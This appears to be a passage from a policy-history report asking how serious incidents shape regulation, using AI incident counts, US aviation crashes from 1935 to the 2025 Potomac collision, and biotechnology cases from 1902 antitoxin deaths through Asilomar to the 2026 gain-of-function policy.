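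The entries also vary in seriousness. In one, an automated name-reader skipped some graduates at a college ceremony in Arizona. Another concerns a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school, reportedly involving an AI targeting system. The largest group in the batch, with 27 entries, covers scams and impersonation, while 11 entries concern AI agents and cybersecurity. A rate based on all of these would be a poor guide to what follows a serious failure at a frontier lab.

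The total also depends on which database is used. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from news reports. In November 2026 it listed about 18,935, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. If ten standing regimes had followed AI incidents (an invented number), the rate would be about 5 per thousand using the AI Incident Database and 0.5 per thousand using the OECD monitor. Both rates would also treat each incident as a separate chance of regulation, although legislators may act on dozens of similar cases at once. For instance, a law against sexual deepfakes could be a response to all 12 cases of synthetic sexual abuse in the May to July batch and many earlier ones.

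### Public opinion

An incident can also affect regulation by changing what voters want. To measure this properly, researchers need to ask comparable groups the same question before and after the event, and again once the news has faded. For the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that would mean polls from June, August and sometime in 2027. A single poll long after an event is harder to interpret. The 1987 finding on hazardous waste, for example, can't show how much of the public's concern came from Love Canal.

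According to a review in Prospect, scandals lose their power to bring about change when people are already very certain of their opinions. The review cites a 2023 survey by Culpepper and Lee of 36,000 people in Britain, France, Germany and the United States. Americans were unusually certain that they understood climate change well enough to have an opinion, though their views on it were not unusual. The survey did not test how people react to a scandal. The review's other example is cryptocurrency, where the 2022 downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the exchange FTX, could have prompted reform.

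Opinion on AI may be less fixed. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found broad support for regulating AI. Support was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk and among those who knew more about it, but did not vary with political ideology or trust in government. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) draws on earlier research to conclude that ideology and trust in institutions do affect how people see regulation. It also reports that support tends to rise when people learn of specific risks, such as misuse in surveillance or discrimination in automated decisions.

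Neither work tested whether a serious AI incident increases support for regulation by making the risk more vivid. People who already consider AI dangerous may differ from others in many ways, and reading about a type of risk differs from hearing that something has gone wrong. Where most people already favour regulation, support also has limited room to grow. An incident in those countries may matter more by making legislators treat the issue as urgent than by persuading the public that AI needs rules.

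## Air crashes and the making of aviation regulators

The United States has regulated flying since 1926, and crashes have reshaped the regulator several times. With the official records, we can compare what reformers had planned before an accident with what Congress did after it, which was not possible in the statistical studies.

### A senator's death and the Act of 1938

On 6 May 1935 a Transcontinental and Western Air (TWA) airliner crashed near Atlanta, Missouri, killing five of the eight people aboard, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The Bureau of Air Commerce, which oversaw flying and ran the navigation aids, investigated and blamed the weather forecast, the pilot and TWA's ground staff, according to the official chronology reproduced by Aireform. In June 1936 a Senate committee under Royal Copeland, the sponsor of the drug bill, blamed faulty navigation aids instead.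 Time described five days of hearings in which nearly every witness condemned the Bureau, until its assistant director jumped up and shouted "That's a lie!"

The main proposal, an independent authority over the airlines, predated the dispute. Congress had set up a commission on aviation in 1934, and *Civil Aeronautics Act (1938)* reports that the commission called for such an authority the next year. Bills to create one then stalled because, according to Time's *Transport* (1938), the Post Office and the Bureau both stood to lose political influence. Roosevelt signed the Civil Aeronautics Act on 23 June 1938, two days before the drug law and more than three years after the crash.

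The Act created a Civil Aeronautics Authority to regulate safety and decide which airlines could fly which routes. It included a three-member board to investigate accidents, according to the University of Central Florida's *Civil Aeronautics Authority*. After Cutting's death, senators had a personal reason to examine the Bureau, and their inquiry gave them grounds to replace it. But the airlines also wanted protection from competition, and Congress took so long to pass the Act that the crash's contribution is hard to isolate. The link between the crash and the Act is weaker than the one between the elixir deaths and the new-drug clause.

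### The airways before the Grand Canyon collision

In 1940 Roosevelt split the Authority. The Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA) ran air traffic control from within the Commerce Department. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) regulated the airlines, wrote the safety rules and investigated accidents.

As the jet age approached, air traffic controllers were still using methods from the 1930s. According to *FAA's Silver Anniversary* (Milner and Garonzik, 1983), controllers calculated each plane's position from its pilot's radio reports and could locate it to within five miles at best. They therefore kept planes at the same altitude at least ten minutes, or 30 to 100 miles, apart. Faster planes needed more room, so the system could handle fewer of them.

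In 1948, specialists recommended modern radio beacons and radar that civil and military aircraft would share. The Truman administration adopted the plan in 1949, but the Korean War made the government less willing to spend money on it. In 1953 a senior Commerce Department official reported that all was well, and the department kept cutting the CAA's share of its budget. By 1955 the CAA had only as many staff as in 1947, although airline passenger traffic had doubled since 1949.

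In the five years before 1955 there were 65 midair collisions. Milner and Garonzik write that these attracted little notice because they involved small planes and few deaths each. In January 1955 a company plane and a small TWA airliner collided over Cincinnati, killing 15 people. With delays also getting worse, President Dwight Eisenhower ordered a study, which found in January 1956 that the risk of collision had become critical. On 10 February, more than four months before the disaster usually credited with the reform, Edward Curtis took charge of drawing up a national plan (Eisenhower, *Special Message to the Congress*, 1958).

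### The collision of 30 June 1956

Two airliners left Los Angeles three minutes apart that morning, a TWA Super Constellation with 70 people aboard and a United Air Lines DC-7 with 58. Controllers assigned TWA to 19,000 feet and United to 21,000. Both captains had said they might leave the route, weather permitting, to show their passengers the Grand Canyon.

The TWA captain asked to climb to 21,000 feet to avoid a build-up of cloud. Controllers refused because the United flight was at that altitude. He then asked to fly 1,000 feet above the cloud tops, and they agreed. This put TWA under visual flight rules, which made its pilots responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft. The cloud tops were so high that TWA climbed to 21,000 feet anyway. Nobody told the United crew, and no regulation required anyone to. The planes collided over the Grand Canyon in daylight and good weather, killing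 all 128 people on board the two aircraft.

The CAB concluded that the pilots had not seen each other in time. It also cited a lack of traffic information, which it attributed to inadequate facilities and too few controllers. Nobody could plausibly blame the crash on one reckless pilot, because both crews had been entitled to fly as they did. Milner and Garonzik say Congress and the public first learned from the crash how primitive air traffic control was.

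Less than a week after searchers recovered the last body, CAA officials went before a Senate committee and obtained funds for 82 long-range radars and hundreds of beacons. Before the crash, the Commerce Secretary had thought $5 million ample for modernisation. The sum more than tripled the next year and reached 25 times the original figure the year after.

Even with more radar, no one had authority over all the airspace. The CAA could not write its own safety rules, and it had to take airspace disputes with the military to interdepartmental committees. In May 1957 Curtis recommended an independent Federal Aviation Agency (FAA) with power over civil and military traffic. That August, Congress set up a temporary board to develop equipment and asked for a full reorganisation plan by 15 January 1959.

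### Two more collisions and the Act of 1958

A military jet hit an airliner near Las Vegas on 21 April 1958, killing 49 people, and another hit an airliner over Brunswick, Maryland, on 20 May, killing 12. The day after the second collision, Senator Mike Monroney of Oklahoma introduced a bill to create the FAA, with 33 co-sponsors. Eisenhower sent Congress a message supporting a new agency on 13 June and signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August, nearly 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision.

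Eisenhower's message is unusually useful evidence of what would have happened without the Maryland collision. He wrote that he had planned to propose the agency early in the next session of Congress, but the collision persuaded him to do it at once. If so, the 12 deaths brought the law forward by perhaps six months to a year. Eisenhower wanted the law passed quickly, so he had reason to stress the urgency, but he had no reason to invent an earlier plan. Congress had also already set its own deadline in writing.

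The effect of the Grand Canyon collision is harder to measure. The FAA's account, *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, calls it a major factor in the agency's creation. The FAA's *A Historical Perspective* gives the approaching introduction of jet airliners as much weight as the collisions. *Air Law*, a law review note on the Act, says that even after Curtis had reported, it took several tragedies to rouse Congress. The Grand Canyon deaths clearly led to the funding. They also made it easier to win support for Curtis's plan, although work on the plan had already begun.

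The FAA took over the CAA's functions and the CAB's power to write safety rules. Nobody else in the executive branch could overrule its Administrator on safety. The agency opened on 31 December 1958 and soon showed that a standing regulator can respond to an incident without deaths or a new statute. According to an FAA chronology (2022), a Pan Am jet fell from 35,000 feet to 6,000 over the Atlantic in February 1959 while its captain was in the passenger cabin. Everyone survived. By April the FAA was strictly enforcing an often-ignored rule that crew members stay at their stations.

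### Why the investigators left the regulator

An agency that controls air traffic has a motive to blame crashes on pilots. The first federal aviation regulator also kept its accident findings secret. *The "Rock"* (Johnson, 2000) traces the end of that policy to the March 1931 TWA crash that killed Notre Dame football coach Knute Rockne. Newspapers and politicians had been demanding disclosure since late 1928.

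The argument over Cutting's death showed that publishing findings did not make the investigators independent. The separate board created in 1938 lasted only until the 1940 reorganisation gave its work to the CAB. The CAB then both wrote the safety rules and judged whether they had failed. The 1958 Act ended that conflict of interest by moving rule-writing to the FAA and leaving the CAB to determine the probable cause of accidents. Eisenhower wanted the public to have a board "divorced from immediate responsibility for traffic control".

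The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took over investigations in 1967. At first it relied on the Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA, for administrative support. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 removed it from the department the following year. Congress reasoned that investigators must be free to criticise other agencies and their officials, and that they could do so properly only if their own agency was completely separate from them.

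The NTSB can take possession of wreckage, demand records and subpoena witnesses, but it cannot write a rule, ground an aircraft or fine an airline. The Secretary of Transportation has to answer its recommendations within 90 days but may reject them. Litigants cannot use the Board's reports as evidence in a suit for damages, although the facts its investigators gather are often available to them.

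Even before the NTSB existed, the FAA could reject safety recommendations. After a Lockheed Electra lost a wing over Indiana in March 1960, killing 63 people, the FAA cut the model's top speed within three days. The CAB then unanimously recommended grounding every Electra that had not been inspected since the crash. The FAA's head, Elwood Quesada, refused because he judged the existing speed limits and inspections to be enough.

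In 1972 a cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and the crew landed safely. The near miss revealed the fault, and the NTSB, an independent body, recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor. Only the FAA could require those changes, and it chose to accept a voluntary programme of repairs by the manufacturer instead. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

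### Colgan Air 3407 and the 1,500-hour rule

On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, and crashed into a house. All 49 people aboard and one on the ground died. The NTSB found that the captain had responded to the stall warning by pulling the nose up when he should have lowered it. The agency made recommendations on training, fatigue and pilots' records, but did not ask for a minimum number of flying hours.

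In 2010, after a long campaign by the families of those killed in the 2009 Colgan Air crash, Congress required airline first officers to hold the same certificate as captains, which normally takes 1,500 flight hours. Previously, a first officer could start with about 250. The FAA's 2013 rule allowed lower totals for military pilots and graduates of approved aviation courses. The 1,500-hour threshold would not have excluded either Colgan pilot, since the captain already had 3,379 hours and the first officer 2,244.

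Defenders of the rule reply that the captain's hours when Colgan hired him matter more than his hours at the time of the crash. He had only about 600 when he was hired, so the rule would have made him gain more experience before he flew passengers. The certificate also came to require a course with simulator practice in stalls, which addresses what went wrong. No accident killed more than one person aboard a US airliner between the Colgan crash and January 2025.

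That safety record is impressive, but it doesn't show how much the hours requirement contributed, because the FAA introduced new rules on rest and stall training in the same few years and the accident rate had already been falling for a long time. Regional airlines argue that the rule mainly makes pilots scarce and that hours in a small single-engine plane teach little about flying an airliner. They also point to Europe, where airlines hire first officers with far less experience. The rule's defenders have the stronger argument about the captain's hiring, but the case for 1,500 hours in particular remains weak. The FAA already had the power to raise the requirement, so Congress was overriding its judgement more than filling a gap in the law.

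### The 737 MAX and the certification law of 2020

On 5 October 2018 Congress enacted a law encouraging the FAA to delegate more safety checks to manufacturers' employees. On 29 October a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had triggered flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down, and Boeing had not described the software in the pilots' manuals.

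The FAA responded with an emergency directive on how crews should handle such a failure, and the planes kept flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same software activated, killing 157. Other countries grounded the model first, and the United States followed on 13 March. The FAA had handled the first crash as a technical problem, but the second discredited its solution and turned attention to how the plane had won approval.

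The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law in December 2020 as part of a large spending bill. It requires manufacturers to disclose details of safety-critical systems to the FAA. It also gives the agency more control over the company employees who act on its behalf and forbids employers to put undue pressure on them. The Act still allows this delegation, which critics regard as the original fault. Supporters of delegation answer that the FAA could not hire enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so the practical choice is whether to supervise delegation well or badly.

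Congress soon relaxed part of the 2020 Act, which had required airliners certified after December 2022 to have a modern system for alerting crews to faults. Two versions of the 737 MAX lacked such a system and were still uncertified that month, and Congress lifted the deadline in return for other safety improvements. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing. The FAA's head, Michael Whitaker, later admitted that the agency had been "too hands-off". But the incident is poor evidence that the Act failed, because the missing bolts were a manufacturing failure and the Act dealt mainly with the approval of designs.

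### The Potomac collision of January 2025

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided over the Potomac River near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. A year later the NTSB approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA and eight to the Army. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), a helicopter route ran directly beneath the path of landing airliners. Neither aircraft had equipment that could give an effective warning so close to the ground.

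In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the Board's chair, Jennifer Homendy (2026), told Congress about warnings that had gone on for more than a decade. A military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013. Controllers then proposed moving or removing that part of the helicopter route, and proposed it again in later years, without success. They also asked to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, but the FAA declined because its chart standards used "hotspots" only for movements on the ground. Between June 2022 and May 2025, an automatic system flagged 874 potentially risky events around the airport, and FAA reviewers classed none as a near midair collision.

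Homendy also reported that the FAA had repeatedly failed to give investigators information they requested, even after agreeing to provide it. The Board's legal independence did not guarantee the FAA's cooperation, but it let the Board publish that complaint and name the FAA's inaction as part of the probable cause.

The first lasting change was a rule that took effect on 23 January 2026, permanently barring helicopters from a designated area near the airport except on essential operations (FAA, 2026). The rule fully carried out one NTSB recommendation, and the FAA issued it under its existing powers.

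Congress acted less directly. The dispute was over ADS-B, a system whose "Out" component broadcasts an aircraft's position and whose "In" component shows pilots the traffic around them. The NTSB found that a collision-avoidance system using ADS-B In could have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position because the military had an exemption for sensitive missions and used it even on training flights.

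In December 2025 Congress passed a defence bill with a clause on military helicopters near Washington. Homendy objected that the clause allowed waivers and did not require training flights to use ADS-B Out (AIN, 2025). According to Flying's *Senate Passes Helicopter Safety Legislation*, the Senate had too little time left to amend the bill, but it also passed the ROTOR Act, which would override the clause. The Pentagon endorsed the ROTOR Act, then withdrew its support days before the House vote, citing cost and security. Reuters' *US House fails to pass aviation safety bill after Pentagon drops support* (2026) reports that the House voted 264 to 133 for the act, one vote short of the two-thirds needed under a fast-track procedure.

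The House passed its own ALERT Act in April by 396 votes to 10. The families of the dead objected that it relied on equipment not yet ready to install (CBS News, *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*). Negotiators agreed on the terms for civil aircraft on 17 November, but the military terms were still open when Walsh (2026) reported the deal in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*.

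They announced a full agreement on 7 December 2026. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) says it would require ADS-B In, end the military exemption for routine flights, and create a joint office of the FAA and the Defense Department. More than 22 months after the collision, the helicopter rule was in force, but neither chamber had voted on the main bill. ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reported that leaders expected to attach it to a year-end package.

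### What the cases show about mechanism

| Case | Authority missing | Proposal ready | Main target of blame | Response | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting crash, 1935 | An independent regulator | Yes, in outline | The Bureau of Air Commerce | Civil Aeronautics Authority | Split in 1940; federal regulation continued |
| Collisions of 1956 and 1958 | One body over civil and military airspace | Study under way in 1956; full plan by 1958 | The air traffic system | FAA | Yes |
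| Colgan, 2009 | Little; the FAA could already set pilot standards | Partly | The captain, then training and hiring | Hours rule and other duties | Yes, still disputed |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Some control over delegated checks | Partly | Boeing and the FAA | Stricter certification law | Mostly; Congress lifted one deadline |
| Potomac, 2025 | Little over the route; more over military exemptions | Yes, for the route | The FAA and the Army | Helicopter rule; bill pending | Too early to tell |

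In the two cases that produced a new regulator, experts were already working on reform when the best-known crash happened. Deaths helped them get money, votes or an earlier date for the reforms. This supports Kingdon's account of prepared proposals, and Eisenhower's message makes the 1958 example stronger than most. But preparation alone was not enough. The plan for modern airways went without proper funding from 1949 to 1956, and the controllers who wanted to move the helicopter route waited from 2013 until after the collision.

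Responses to accidents also changed once a strong regulator existed. After 1958, crashes led to directives, new duties for the FAA or limits on its discretion, but none led to its replacement. Counting new agencies would therefore miss nearly all of these responses, though aviation would look exceptionally responsive if new rules were counted instead. Some of those rules were responses to near misses, which the regulator could learn about partly through confidential reports from pilots.

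The number of deaths does not explain the timing of legislation well. A bill was in the Senate the day after a collision that killed 12 people, because the Curtis plan was finished and two larger disasters were fresh in memory. In 1953, the same collision might have gone almost unnoticed, as 65 others did.

Historians chose these cases for the reforms that followed, so the cases can't be used to estimate the probability that a crash will lead to a law. In early 1956, American pilots reported as many as half a dozen near misses on some days, and almost none of these led to a change in the law.

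## Biotechnology: rules made after deaths and rules made before any

Aviation regulators mostly learned from crashes and near misses. Biotechnology also has rules that followed deaths, but in one famous case scientists asked for limits on their own work before it had hurt anyone. That case matters to AI labs deciding what to disclose because it offers evidence on whether early candour leaves a field with less regulation or just a different kind.

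### Contaminated antitoxin and the Act of 1902

In 1901 doctors treated diphtheria with an antitoxin made from horse blood serum. The FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products* (2002) reports that local establishments made it without central controls. In St. Louis the serum came from a retired milk-wagon horse named Jim, which produced more than 30 quarts before it caught tetanus. Some of the contaminated serum still reached patients, and 13 children died.

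US Deadly Events' *Tetanus tainted (horse blood) diphtheria antitoxin, St Louis, MO* quotes a paper by Ross DeHovitz on the findings of a commission that reported in February 1902. A janitor had bottled the serum without fully understanding the danger, and a doctor in the health department knew of it but neglected to make sure that someone destroyed the stock. The commission wanted both men dismissed. If the blame had stopped with them, the theory of framing contests would predict little change in the law. But nine children in New Jersey had also died after receiving contaminated smallpox vaccine, and the carelessness of two employees in Missouri could not explain those deaths.

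Congress passed the Biologics Control Act that summer, giving the federal government its first control over how companies made vaccines, serums and antitoxins. From August 1903 manufacturers needed an annual licence, a qualified scientist to supervise production, and labels with an expiry date. Inspectors could visit their plants, and officials could suspend or revoke a licence. These standing rules were in force 35 years before Elixir Sulfanilamide led Congress to require safety tests for ordinary drugs.

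The Act is poor evidence that public outrage leads to legislation, since President Theodore Roosevelt signed it without comment or publicity, according to an FDA history. The Medical Society of the District of Columbia had promoted the bill, and large manufacturers stood to gain if it drove out careless rivals. The deaths probably mattered more to these doctors and manufacturers than to voters.

### The Cutter vaccine, 1955

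In April 1955 the government licensed Jonas Salk's killed-virus polio vaccine after a trial involving 1.8 million children. But two batches from Cutter Laboratories in California contained live virus. More than 260 people contracted polio, including relatives and neighbours of vaccinated children, and about ten died. On 7 May the Surgeon General recommended halting all polio vaccination until officials had inspected every manufacturer's plant and reviewed the safety tests.

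The government could already license and inspect Cutter, but it had a small staff and relied heavily on manufacturers' own test records. In 1954 Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, saw monkeys become paralysed after she injected them with Cutter's vaccine, but her superiors did not act on the warning. After the deaths, officials tightened the production and testing standards and expanded the vaccine laboratory at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, into the Division of Biologics Standards. As in aviation after 1958, a disaster under an existing regulator led to a stronger regulator rather than a new kind of law.

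### Jesse Gelsinger, 1999

In gene therapy, doctors try to treat a disease by putting a working gene into a patient's cells. Jesse Gelsinger was an 18-year-old with a fairly mild form of a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. In September 1999 he joined a University of Pennsylvania trial that tested the safety of a treatment and offered volunteers no medical benefit. Researchers infused him with a modified cold virus carrying the gene, and he died four days later after a severe immune reaction.

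An ethics board had approved the trial. AI Impacts traces the legal requirement for such boards to a 1974 law prompted by two scandals. In the Tuskegee study, doctors had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, and at Willowbrook in New York, researchers had deliberately infected children with hepatitis.

FDA investigators found that Gelsinger's ammonia level had exceeded the limit in the trial's own rules. The team had also failed to report earlier volunteers' serious side effects promptly, and its consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after a similar treatment. In January 2000 the FDA halted the institute's human trials. When the NIH asked other researchers who used the same type of virus for their records, they disclosed 691 serious adverse events. They had reported only 39 of these as the agency's rules required.

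Congress held hearings but passed no gene therapy law. The FDA and the NIH demanded monitoring plans and enforced reporting more strictly, and the health department opened a new office to protect research volunteers. The university later paid about $517,000 to settle federal claims. The main failure was in complying with a duty to report that already existed. The NIH had imposed that duty through guidelines that grew out of a dispute in which nobody had died.

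### Recombinant DNA: the pause and Asilomar

Recombinant DNA is made by joining pieces of DNA, often from different species. When the technique appeared in the early 1970s, nobody knew whether a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, could infect people. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* adds that much of the early work was done by biochemists, who had less experience than microbiologists in handling biological risks.

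Scientists at a 1973 conference decided to make their concerns public. *A Controversy On Tape* describes the resulting 1974 letter in *Science* and *Nature*, in which Paul Berg of Stanford and other leading molecular biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments until an international meeting could assess the risks. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee. They could not enforce the pause, but researchers seem to have observed it.

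The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24–27 February 1975. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that individual scientists organised it. The participants, who included lawyers and journalists, mostly discussed how the research should proceed, not whether it should. They agreed that researchers should plan containment into each experiment and match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk.

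In June 1976 the NIH turned these principles into guidelines. Its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, composed mainly of biomedical researchers, ranked laboratories from P1, with the fewest precautions, to P4, with the most. It also required some experiments to use strains of bacteria or viruses that were unlikely to spread to humans, and it banned other experiments. European scientists worked on their own rules, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) credits the European Molecular Biology Organization with influencing guidelines on both sides of the ocean.

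Institutions that took NIH money had to follow the American guidelines as a condition of their grants. This created a standing set of rules imposed by contract, but a private company without a grant could ignore them.

### Cambridge writes its own rules

The guidelines did not satisfy everyone. In an open letter to the Asilomar participants, the Boston branch of Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, had argued that a wider community needed a say. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the argument reached local politics when Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some Harvard biologists objected on safety grounds and invited a city councillor to observe the university's discussions. In June 1976 a newspaper cover story, "Biohazards at Harvard", reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

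Vellucci had long confronted Harvard, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. At public hearings, he asked whether such experiments belonged in one of the country's most densely populated cities, and warned that sewers overflowed into the Charles River. His objections turned a question of research policy into one of public health, over which cities had broad powers.

The council imposed a three-month moratorium on all recombinant DNA work and appointed a board of residents, including clerical workers, doctors and a former mayor, to study the risks. The board reported in January 1977 that scientists should not settle such questions among themselves, and it recommended more safeguards than the NIH required. The council adopted them in an ordinance that banned P4 work and created a permanent city committee. "We need to be cloning now," said David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate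 at MIT, who complained that the ordinance forbade research the NIH allowed.

The ordinance suited companies better than scientists had expected. Biogen, an early biotechnology firm, considered other towns but preferred Cambridge, partly because the debate there was settled, while neighbouring towns might still impose a ban. In 1980 Biogen discovered that the city had accidentally repealed its rules two years earlier, and helped negotiate new ones. The company accepted inspections and health monitoring but resisted a yearly review that could have closed its plant.

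On 4 June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink while the company was seeking permission for a much larger plant. Biogen's president had to take samples from sewer drains and answer officials' questions, but the release did not stop the plant. No residents came to that year's hearing on the expansion to object. By then the city had rules and a committee, and it wanted the jobs and taxes. Around 90 communities in Greater Boston had similar regulations by 2024.

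### The federal bills that failed

In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission to regulate companies as well as universities. A committee of federal agencies had concluded that new legislation was needed because no existing law clearly covered all the research.

Scientific societies lobbied against strict controls, and new evidence supported their case. Specialists who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, that June concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a germ that could cause epidemics. Kennedy withdrew support for the commission in the autumn, and none of the bills became law. Oversight stayed with the NIH, which soon began to relax its guidelines. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*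 attributes the relaxation to a better understanding of the risks.

Much of what usually precedes a new law was present: public attention, a gap in authority and a draft to fill it. There was no victim, and a death might have changed the outcome. But the bills' opponents were also well organised, and a serious accident would have contradicted the reassuring evidence they relied on.

### Did candour keep control or narrow the debate?

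*Pathogen Security* gives the favourable account: "By being proactive, scientists avoided restrictive legislation." It adds that guidelines are easy to update as scientists learn more, and that institutions without federal funding came to follow them too.

Critics agree that scientists kept control but object to how they did it. In Scheffler's account of the historian Herbert Gottweis's work, treating the matter as one of graded risks allowed criticism of the technique's safety but kept molecular biologists at the centre of its regulation. This approach left out other subjects. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* shows that many people saw the research as a step towards redesigning human beings, which had been publicly debated since the 1960s. In 1975 the *New York Times* linked it to curing disease and to "armies of obedient slaves". Even the Cambridge board, which had no reason to protect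 molecular biologists, decided that the philosophical issues were beyond its task.

The evidence for the narrowing is good, since both the Asilomar discussions and the NIH guidelines focused on containment. The evidence that candour prevented legislation is weaker. The 1974 letter drew attention to the risk, so without it Congress might never have drafted the bills that scientists then helped to defeat. Congress may instead have lost interest because there was no known harm. The scientists' early warning clearly gave them influence over the first rules, though in Cambridge it also gave their critics a chance to challenge them.

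### Dangerous pathogens, from 2011 to 2024

Gain-of-function research alters germs in ways that can make them more harmful or transmissible, often to learn how they might evolve. By 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The main public argument began after the work was finished, while the papers were awaiting publication, whereas Berg and colleagues had warned of the risks before most of the experiments they feared were done.

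A government advisory board first recommended publishing the papers without some details. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) recounts that this compromise proved unworkable, so the board had to choose between full publication and none. In March 2012 it backed publication. Influenza researchers had meanwhile begun a voluntary pause, planned for 60 days, that lasted about a year.

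Three laboratory accidents became public in the summer of 2014. Dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax. Workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the National Institutes of Health campus. The CDC also disclosed that it had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Nobody fell ill, and none of the accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment. Even so, in October the White House paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. Critics had already called for limits on that research, and the accidents made it harder to trust assurances about laboratory safety.

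| Date | Measure | What prompted it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Federal review of risky research on 15 listed germs and toxins | The H5N1 papers | The government added duties for universities in 2014 and replaced both policies in 2026 |
| October 2014 | Funding pause for some influenza, SARS and MERS experiments | Laboratory accidents and the earlier dispute | The government lifted it in December 2017 |
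| 2017 | Special review before funding research that might create a pandemic pathogen | The need for a system to replace the pause | The 2026 policy replaced it |
| May 2024 | One policy covering a wider range of experiments | COVID-19 and research in Wuhan | An executive order overtook it the day before it was due to take effect |
| July 2026 | Ban on federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research | The executive order of May 2025 | Agencies were still preparing guidance in mid-November 2026 |

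COVID-19 increased the pressure for stricter rules even though scientists and governments still disagreed about whether the virus came from a laboratory. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributed the 2024 policy to the pandemic and to concern about US-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan. It also noted that the rules were narrower than an earlier proposal. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of government policy, gave the rules an A minus. In December 2023, AI Impacts had written that the laboratory-leak hypothesis had led to no significant policy changes. The 2024 policy made that judgement out of date within five months, so four years may be too short to conclude that an incident has changed nothing.

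### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

Universities had prepared to follow the 2024 policy from 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Donald Trump signed an order giving officials 120 days to revise or replace it (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). In July, the Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that it was unclear whether the older policies applied in the meantime. The NIH suspended about 40 experiments that month, and the White House then missed its September deadline (Reason, 2025).

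The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order. It bans federal funding for research that could make a germ more dangerous in any of seven ways and have serious consequences for society. A single independent body must review research that might produce such a result before an agency can fund it. A scientist whose project unexpectedly meets the definition must stop and notify the government within 24 hours. Violators can lose access to federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

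These powers are substantial, but they still depend on federal funding. The policy only encourages institutions without that funding to adopt similar procedures, and it acknowledges that stopping the research nationwide would require a statute. The gap that Congress left for private work in 1977 therefore remains for this research.

Microbiologists also dispute the scope of the ban. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that it would be better to invest in safe facilities and training than to prohibit research that helps to detect and treat disease. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that Lipsitch said the policy could be anything from too permissive to too restrictive, depending on how officials apply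 it. Lipsitch's objection is convincing because the definition depends on "significant negative societal consequences", which experts could judge very differently.

Agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance. According to Harvard Medical School's tracker *Immediate*, whose latest notices were from 16 November, the NIH had not yet set its requirements and the suspended projects were still on hold.

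Frequent revision is not necessarily a failure. In Senate testimony, Wolinetz (2024) argued that oversight has to be flexible because science advances faster than policy. But universities spent a year preparing for rules that never properly took effect, and researchers then had to stop work without knowing what the new rules would allow. Successive administrations could change the policies quickly because they were conditions of funding rather than laws.

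### How the DNA committee lost its role

The recombinant DNA guidelines have the same contractual basis, yet they have lasted for 50 years. One reason may be that the NIH kept amending them in small steps, often by handing decisions to committees at individual institutions. As ordinary laboratory work came to seem less risky, the national advisory committee spent more of its time on gene therapy, reviewing proposed trials in public.

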